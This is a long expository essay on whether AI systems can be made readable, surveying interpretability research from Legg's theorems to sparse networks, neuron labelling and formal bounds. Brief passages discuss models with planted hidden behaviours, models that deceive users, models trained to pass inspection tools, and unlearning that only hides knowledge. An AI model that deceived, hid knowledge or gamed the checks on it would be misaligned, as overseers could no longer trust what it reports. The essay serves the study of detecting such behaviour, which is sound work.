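Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asked whether the programmers of a readable AI would write facts such as "tires are usually black" into its source code. If they did, the code would become too long to read, because there are many kinds of tyre, some aren't black, and black ones don't look black when muddy. If they didn't, the source code would have to define an algorithm that learned about tyres. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky has always considered GPT-3 inscrutable.

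Yudkowsky had long since rejected hand-written facts, so he needs a learning algorithm whose results are easier to read than GPT-3's. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn doubts that one exists, and argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that language models are hard to read because of the subject matter they learn. People write about a huge range of real and imaginary things, and a model that predicts their writing as well as GPT-4 does has to represent something about all of them. 1a3orn predicts that any other kind of learning system that did this equally well would also be very hard to read at first.

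1a3orn also thinks that matrices are easier to study than the known alternatives. Brains, too, consist of a huge number of simple connected units, but their cells fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection can take a lot of work. A computer works through its matrices in a fixed order and can copy every number. This is a good reason to prefer neural networks to artificial brain tissue, but it is weaker evidence that nothing more readable is possible, because evolution and gradient descent both produce whatever works, whether or not it is easy to read.

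Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) argues that AI based on logic or probability seems more readable than a neural network to some people only because of the labels on its variables. In a standard textbook diagram, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram is easy to follow with these labels. The mathematics would work just as well with random strings in place of "rain" and "sprinkler", but a reader would then learn very little from the diagram. Naming a variable "tree" doesn't show that it tracks trees. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

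One reader pointed out that Wentworth's title overstates his case. A system that needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but nobody can read either one that needs a trillion or one that needs a quadrillion.

In a later discussion, a critic gave the example of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Python needs only `(a + b) % 12`, whereas a neural network may learn a roundabout method that uses waves. The reply was that no program this simple could do what a general AI does. A fairer comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. The Python would be only slightly easier to read. So replacing networks with logic would probably not be enough to make a capable AI readable.

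### Collatz and restricted construction

Engineers who need a secure product usually restrict how they build it, rather than building it by any method that works and trying to secure it afterwards. One person who replied to Byrnes suggested the same rule for AI, but wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had meant this. The rule resembles Dijkstra's advice to write programs in a form that makes them manageable to prove correct. The same person thought that methods for reliably producing harmless AI probably exist, but doubted that anyone could prove GPT-3's 175 billion numbers safe after training.

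A very small program shows how badly a proof can go when nobody has planned for it:

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3*n + 1
```

The program halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, then stops. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every positive whole number. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades without finding a proof when the reply to Byrnes cited it in 2025.

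A program can be hard to reason about even without a large store of facts. Anyone can read these five lines and still not know whether they always finish. A programmer who needs a guarantee that they do can replace the first line with one that repeats the step at most 1,000 times. The new program clearly stops, but it gives up on any number that needs more steps.

The designers of a provably safe AI would need restrictions like this that still left the AI capable enough to be useful. The person who proposed the approach didn't name any, and it is much harder to determine whether such restrictions exist than whether restrictions help.

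### A large store in a known format

A large store of data can be quite readable if people know its format. A route planner, for example, stores millions of roads. Nobody has read the whole list, but every record has the same fields, such as two junctions, a length and a speed limit, so anyone can look up a road and check it. The planner can find the fastest route by a method that Dijkstra published in 1959, and programmers can prove that method correct. Its goal, the shortest travel time, takes a line or two of source code.

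Several people who answered Byrnes thought Yudkowsky had wanted something similar on a larger scale. One part of the program would turn observations into beliefs in a known form, another would revise those beliefs by a known rule, and a third would choose actions by a stated measure of success. The AI might hold a billion beliefs that no one had read, but its designers would still understand how it formed them and what it was trying to do.

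The route planner's designers knew in advance that it would deal with junctions and roads, but a general AI has to form concepts its designers haven't thought of, so they can't provide a field for each one. This affects its goals too. Travel time is easy to calculate from the fields in the record, but the AI would have to learn the difference between advising people and manipulating them, and what it learned would be stored among its other beliefs. If the goal written in the source code were to maximise whatever entry 48,213 stands for, the designers could read the instruction but wouldn't know what it meant.

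The separation would still help, because the designers would have to understand only one entry and the entries it depends on. How much it would help depends on how far those connections spread, and nobody has built a general AI of this kind to find out.

Cole Wyeth doubts that a readable learner would stay readable. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he labels speculation, he suggests that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. A perfectly compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression, and Wyeth thinks deep knowledge is similar. Real networks are well short of that limit, since engineers often shrink them considerably with little loss of ability. Wyeth also cites Manuel Blum's theorem that for some problems, every program that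 solves the problem has a much faster alternative.

Wyeth's conclusion about safety doesn't depend on these analogies. He points out that a short program isn't necessarily safe, and that even its designers may not be able to tell what it will end up optimising, despite its simplicity. This is already true of the training code of language models.

### What Legg's theorems prove

Wyeth also relied on a result from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Such a predictor *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

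**Theorem 1.** A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

To prove it, take any predictor p and build a sequence to defeat it:

```
x₁ = the opposite of p's first guess
x₂ = the opposite of p's guess after x₁
x₃ = the opposite of p's guess after x₁, x₂
...
```

The predictor p gets every digit wrong. A program that writes this sequence only has to run p and flip each prediction, so it is barely longer than p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as complex as the predictor or simpler.

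**Theorem 2.** For any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although such predictors exist.

Suppose n is a million. A program could search through every proof in the system until it finds one showing that some predictor is this powerful, and then print that predictor. The program can be short, since it needs only the rules of the system and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor. But by Theorem 1, the predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits, so the search must fail. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

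Legg concluded in a paper that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. This is roughly what happened. One LessWrong writer has cited the paper to argue that nobody could ever have fully understood a learned system, but its theorems don't prove this.

They concern worst cases, for one thing. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that begins with a long random string and continues with nothing but zeros, however complex that string is. Legg also proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence that some program can write reasonably quickly, which he defined as taking fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth digit. For the hundredth digit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. So the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, and it is hard to see why ordinary text or images would resemble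 them. (The short predictor is hopelessly slow, so it isn't a practical design either.)

Theorem 1 also concerns information that a predictor needs before it starts and can't learn from the sequence. Byrnes and 1a3orn were discussing what a system learns from its data. Wyeth connects the two by treating a trained language model as the predictor, since such a model can learn from the text in its prompt. This is legitimate, but the result still applies only to the worst cases.

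Complexity in Legg's sense measures how long a program is, not how hard it is to read. The route planner's list of roads is very long but fairly readable, and it may be impossible to prove what the very short Collatz program does.

Theorem 2 rules out only proofs that a predictor is extremely powerful. Legg extends both theorems to agents that learn from rewards, where the unprovable claim is again about how capable the agent is. A designer could still try to prove that a capable agent never deletes its own records, or that a rewrite of its code leaves its goal unchanged. Early Friendly AI researchers wanted proofs about goals, which Legg's theorems neither provide nor rule out.

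### Networks trained to be readable

The theorems do not settle how readable a useful system can be, so experiments are a better guide. In Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, Bryon Aragam claims that people can build the biggest neural network they like and still have interpretability "baked in from the beginning". A survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), sorts attempts to do this by five design principles. These include using fewer parts of the network in each calculation and tying its parts to concepts people already use.

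OpenAI tried training sparse models, in which most weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then had few connections for a person to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers cut away everything a model didn't need and called what remained a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

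One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer of the network produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to locate the mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

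A second circuit computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. It did, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Their correct prediction of a failure they hadn't yet seen is strong evidence that they understood the circuit.

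Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a problem.

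A small circuit for one task doesn't fully explain what its weights do elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and about 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

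Limiting the number of active neurons may require less of a sacrifice than removing weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model that predicts the text of children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block could be active at once. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for random guessing. When the text was "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence that the next word was "eat".

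The sparse network needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one to predict equally well. Within the range they tested, Korznikov and colleagues found that the required layer width grew more slowly than the limit on active neurons tightened. Cutting the number of active neurons by a factor of 8, from 64 to 8, required layers about 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times as wide. That is encouraging, but a five-layer model of children's stories has to represent very little of the world, so it hardly tests the claim that a complicated world makes a capable system unreadable.

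Guide Labs tried a far larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which passes its internal state through a "concept module" just before it produces any text. The module splits the state into three parts, so the score for each possible next word or piece of a word is an exact sum:

```
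score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder
```

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, each with a label such as a topic or a tone of writing. A user can see how much each one contributed to the score and turn it up or down. The module makes up 4% of the model. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of comparable models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the loss in performance from adding the module didn't grow as the models got larger.

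Steerling is therefore the best evidence that a model can be made somewhat readable without much sacrifice. But Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The sum explains only the last step, and ordinary layers still determine which concepts are active. A label may also be incomplete, for example if a concept called "sports" carries hidden information about gender. The model has many more unknown concepts than known ones, so an unwanted goal might not appear under any label.

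### Choosing what training teaches

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to keep ordinary networks and control what they learn. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls this "intentional design". In the paper's example, a model trained on mathematics answers written in pirate speech gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire's tools divide each training update into parts labelled in plain English, so in principle someone could keep the part about mathematics and reject the pirate talk.

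Deleting the part of a network that produces pirate speech fails, because the network learns another way to produce it during training. Goodfire reports that other methods avoid this problem. For example, it trained a model to make fewer false statements by using a detector to reward it. Goodfire ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model that training couldn't alter, and the detector still worked on the trained model. So far, these methods mostly work on fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

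Goodfire is aiming for something between a hand-written program and a network that people judge only by its outputs. This is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than a readable list of facts would be, since he cared much more about an AI's goals than about its factual knowledge. But designers would need to recognise an unwanted goal in an update before they could reject it. If they use the same tools to train a model and to inspect it, they may teach it to pass the tools' checks, so Goodfire suggests reserving some tools for inspection.

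Gao and colleagues interpreted their circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, but the larger projects depend on opaque AI. Language models wrote the rules for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's weights, described Korznikov and colleagues' neurons and produced the labels in Guide Labs' concept library. Readable networks may yet become competitive, but a designer in 2006 had no such models to help, and it is doubtful that anyone could have built readable networks before opaque ones.

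## How much of a trained network can be read today

Companies don't train their most capable models to be readable, so researchers trying to understand them have to examine ordinary networks after training. These researchers disagree widely about how much progress they have made. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons (a network's simple units) in one large language model have a single main job. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both estimates can be right, because labeling a network's parts is much easier than explaining its computation.

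### Four tests of understanding

A reader who has worked out how the seven-number invoice network operates can try four things, which get harder in a large network:

1. Label a part. "On when both words are absent" is a label for the hidden unit.
2. Predict behaviour on new inputs. A message about lunch will switch the hidden unit on, so the reader can predict that the network won't flag it.
3. Make a chosen edit. Suppose the office now wants to flag every message with at least one of the words. The reader can set the two weights of −4.2 to 0. The output is then about 0.998 for a message with either word or both, and still 0.10 for a message with neither.
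4. Rule out a behaviour. The original network never flags a message that contains both words. It has only four possible inputs, so the reader can check them all.

No one can check every possible input to a language model because there are too many. Researchers can label the model's parts, predict some of its behavior and make some edits, but success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a label may be correct but too vague to help predict what the model will do.

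### Neurons with several jobs

Most language models are transformers, which process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A neuron calculates one number from the stream, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the stream. To understand what a neuron does, a researcher therefore has to find out both what activates it and what it adds.

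Researchers first tried to interpret neurons in image classifiers, especially InceptionV1, and found some that seemed to make no sense. The most famous responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons. Here is how three concepts can share two neurons:

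```
cat = ( 1.0,   0.00)
car = (−0.5,   0.87)
dog = (−0.5,  −0.87)
```

When the picture shows a cat, the two neurons take the values (1, 0). A later layer checks for a cat by multiplying these values by the two numbers for "cat" and adding the results. The sum is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a dog. If the layer treats negative sums as 0, it identifies all three correctly. But anyone who looks only at the first neuron will see it react to cats, cars and dogs.

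The method gives wrong readings when concepts occur together. A picture of a cat and a car gives (0.5, 0.87), and both readings fall to 0.5. Such errors are rare if most concepts are absent most of the time. They are also smaller in a network with thousands of neurons per layer, because each layer has room for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to each other.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, networks are hard to read because researchers learn very little from studying single neurons. Concepts share a neuron only because they don't interfere much with each other, and the network could have combined them in many other ways.

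### Sparse autoencoders and a traced answer

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the concepts again. As Goedecke describes it, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. They train the autoencoder on these records and get a list of recurring patterns, or features, with the texts in which each one appears. A person or another language model then reads the texts and labels each feature.

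If x is the list of recorded activations, a basic sparse autoencoder works like this:

```
f = max(0, W·x + b)                   strength of each feature
x′ = D·f                              the activations, rebuilt from the features
error = |x − x′|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)   what training tries to reduce
```

Training determines the values of W, b and D. Features usually far outnumber activations. The first part of the error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second part, whose weight λ the researchers choose, keeps most features at zero for any given text.

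By 2024, it was clear that autoencoders lost a lot when they rebuilt a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He complained that most papers hid this by reporting the rise in loss (the model's average prediction error), which looked small.

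A small rise in loss can cancel the benefit of a large increase in training computation. If ten times as much computation lowers a model's loss by 11%, then a 12% rise in loss cancels the benefit of a tenfold increase, and a 26% rise cancels that of a hundredfold increase. The actual relationship varies between models, but large models generally need much more computation for a modest improvement.

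Features become more informative when researchers can trace the circuits that connect them. In the best-known example, from March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features with labels. For this one prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the features after it, and discarded those that made little difference. The main steps that remained were roughly these:

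```
"Dallas"                →  Texas
"capital"               →  name a capital
Texas + name a capital  →  say "Austin"
```

There was also a weaker direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model both recalled the answer and worked it out through Texas. The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers then tested it on the original. They replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The success of this edit is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyze.

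### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata helped establish the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the original example, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no second published example of the right kind. He also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

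Cammarata blames InceptionV1's unreadable last layer on faults in its architecture, and says weak research tools made the problem worse. Engineers later introduced architectural improvements to help deep layers learn, and these also made those layers easier to read. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with the improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

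If neurons mix unrelated concepts because a network has too few neurons, smaller networks should do this more. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular cars. This is strong evidence against superposition in InceptionV1's neurons, though it depends on his judgement of what counts as easy to interpret.

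Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron as two "poles", because a neuron can have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

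In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model for interpretability out of 14, and the median neuron got 0. The rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a simple measure of progress, because both the models and the methods have changed. Cammarata credits both better tools and more modern models.

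He also warns against taking the 90% too literally. The figure depends on how deep in the network the neuron is, what counts as "one thing", and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If researchers count only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%, though from fairly small samples. The Titanic neuron also seemed to respond to some unrelated things, until he noticed that it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The research tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

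Cammarata included an overall score because early readers of the essay wanted at least a rough number. He thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters much more.

### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

His answer is recursive generalization. A neuron learns to detect one thing, then extends to something related, and can extend again from there. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron during training would show how these are connected, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions, one for spelling and one for home repairs.

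Superposition allows a neuron to respond to unrelated features, whereas under recursive generalization each new feature should be a small step from an earlier one. Cammarata retrained the original version of InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they too had expanded from earlier features to similar ones.

However, people can find a connection between almost any two topics after the fact, even if it is only a V shape. A stricter test would be to show judges some pairs of topics from the same neuron and some from different neurons, without telling them which were which. If they rated pairs from the same neuron as related much more often, the connections would probably be real.

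A neuron's output can also reveal a connection that its inputs don't. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

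Superposition may still occur elsewhere in a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers can read many neurons directly but may still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read the residual stream.

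### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The results linked parts of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 regions and a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm in each, about ten will appear active by chance.

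Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem. They review evidence that sparse autoencoders and several other common methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Even methods that change a network's activations to find what causes its outputs can produce such explanations.

A network with random weights usually turns similar texts into similar activations, so the passages that activate one of its neurons most strongly may well share a topic. "Fires on sports reports" could be an accurate label for such a neuron, even though the network hasn't learned to use the neuron for anything.

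A high share of labelled neurons therefore means little until someone compares it with the share that the same method labels in an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 passes a weaker version of this check. When he retrains the original architecture, its deep layers are still messy, so he doesn't find every network readable. His 90% figure for Qwen3-32B has had less scrutiny. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study to test it.

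### From labels to predictions

Cammarata and four colleagues published more detailed measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
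- A model guessed the neuron's activation at each token from the description alone. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the language model worse, and then used the guesses in its place. When the neuron was firing strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

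The 95% is less impressive than it looks, since a vague description such as "American places" would separate a passage about Colorado from most random text. The 73% is better evidence. Switching off a useless neuron would do no damage, so even an accurate label for one couldn't get this score. The text-writing test also checks predictions about new inputs. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

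They also found that most activations have little effect on any given token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% for each token raised the loss by 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the 92.2% covers only neurons in the chosen experts. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies here too. If ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, a 2.9% rise makes the model about as good as one trained with a little over half the computation.

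When inneratom-ai applied the same loss limit to 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. Because the largest has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who spent one minute on each would take almost 4,800 hours to read the neurons behind a single token. AI agents can read much faster, but somebody still has to combine 286,000 descriptions into an explanation.

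Ordinary text may also be the wrong material for testing these descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand these models partly because the models behave unexpectedly in new situations. testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. A description should also allow better predictions than a person could make from reading the prompt alone. Tigges and colleagues have shown that short descriptions predict a good deal about strong activations, but a safety team needs to predict what the whole model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

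### Edits that work

Researchers can often change a model's behaviour through neurons they have labelled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. They then steered the model by adding more of a neuron's output to that stream, much as Anthropic's researchers had replaced Texas with California. This worked about as well as steering methods that need special training. Neurons used to detect harmful text did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

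Researchers have compared models before and after further training. Some of the models had deliberately planted hidden behaviours, and the changes in individual neurons helped an auditor find them. An auditor needs both versions of a model to make this comparison.

Facts are harder to edit. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, because the model can retrieve the fact in several ways. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts, so a person can follow what they do. But blocking one way of retrieving the fact may leave the others working.

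### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Hilton's group has a much stricter idea of understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers know exactly what each network is for and could label the whole network correctly in a few words, but they want to explain how its particular weights get the answer right as often as they do.

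4o4-ai reports that the largest network ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the larger networks in the collection. It writes in *AlgZoo* that understanding a network with a few hundred parameters should probably become fairly easy before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposed a practical target: estimating a network's loss from its weights, without running it on sample inputs, at least as accurately as one could by spending the same amount of computation on samples. None of the evidence for Cammarata's 90% comes near this standard, and he doesn't claim it does.

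The news summary doesn't include a calculation for Hilton's 0.01%, but an invented example shows how that figure and 90% could both be true. Suppose researchers replaced every neuron in a model with a simulation based on its description. Even if nine out of ten descriptions were good, small errors would build up from layer to layer and might raise the loss by 58%. If each tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by 11%, that rise would cancel four such increases. The simulated model would then be only as good as one trained with a ten-thousandth of the computation, or 0.01%.

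The news summary cites two other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" was a reasonable word for the language-model estimates in October, but it is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, and it was never fair to the work on InceptionV1. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He is probably right about safety, because the new results are mostly about labels, predictions and edits. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and he says how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

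### Finding a bad goal and ruling one out

Nanda has also argued that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned but can't show that it isn't. Dijkstra saw the same limit in software testing, which can reveal bugs but can't prove that there are none. If researchers find features that are active when a model plans to deceive its users, and the deception stops when they switch these features off, they have good evidence of a problem even if they understand nothing else in the network. If they search and find nothing, the model may be honest or their tools may have missed something. To rule out deception, they would have to know that none of the parts they don't understand could produce it.

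Even by Cammarata's figures, the unread part of a network could easily contain a circuit for an unwanted behaviour. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. If researchers don't understand 2–4% of the poles, that leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 unread. By comparison, the circuit that closed quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model had 12 parts, though circuits in ordinary networks are larger.

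A network might produce harmful behavior using only the parts that people can read. A model could have one neuron for passwords, one for polite requests and one for messages from a bank, all with accurate and harmless labels, and use them together to write a fraudulent email. Nobody could tell from the labels whether or when the model would do this.

Shone and Dunlap's work on "unlearning" is a good example of what interpretability can do. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way and concluded that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores could easily have thought the knowledge was gone. But finding no trace of the knowledge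 wouldn't have proved that a model had forgotten it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because nobody understands models' internal mechanisms. He added that the same opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the danger is real. Interpretability tools have since become much better at finding such evidence.

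Some researchers have changed their aims accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and judge its methods by whether they help with those problems.

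## Proofs and estimates about the weights themselves

A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a behaviour, which labels, predictions and edits can't do. The weights define an exact function, and a computer can work out limits on that function even if nobody can say what any neuron is for. So far this works only for fairly small networks and fairly simple properties.

### Bounds for two neurons

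Suppose a tiny network controls an electric heater. Its input x is the number of degrees by which a room is too cold, and its output y is the heater's power in kilowatts:

```
h₁ = max(0, 2x)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 2)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

The units h₁ and h₂ are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. The heater's owner wants a proof that the power never exceeds 3 kW while the room is between 0 and 2 degrees too cold.

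The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces every number with a range and carries the ranges forward:

```
x   is between 0 and 2
h₁  is between 0 and 4
h₂  is between 0 and 2
y   is between 0 − 2 = −2 and 4 − 0 = 4
```

These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the claim, because the upper bound of 4 kW is above the 3 kW limit. The power never exceeds 2 kW. It reaches 2 kW when the room is one degree too cold and stays there as the room gets colder, because h₁ and h₂ then rise at the same rate. y could be 4 only if h₁ were at its highest, which requires x = 2, and h₂ were at its lowest, which requires x to be 1 or less. The calculation includes this impossible case because it doesn't account for how the two units depend on x.

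The bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a deeper network feeds the output of this pair into a second identical pair, then a third, and so on. The true output always stays between 0 and 2, but the interval bounds roughly double each time:

```
after 1 pair:     −2 to 4
after 2 pairs:    −6 to 8
after 3 pairs:    −14 to 16
after 10 pairs:   −2,046 to 2,048
```

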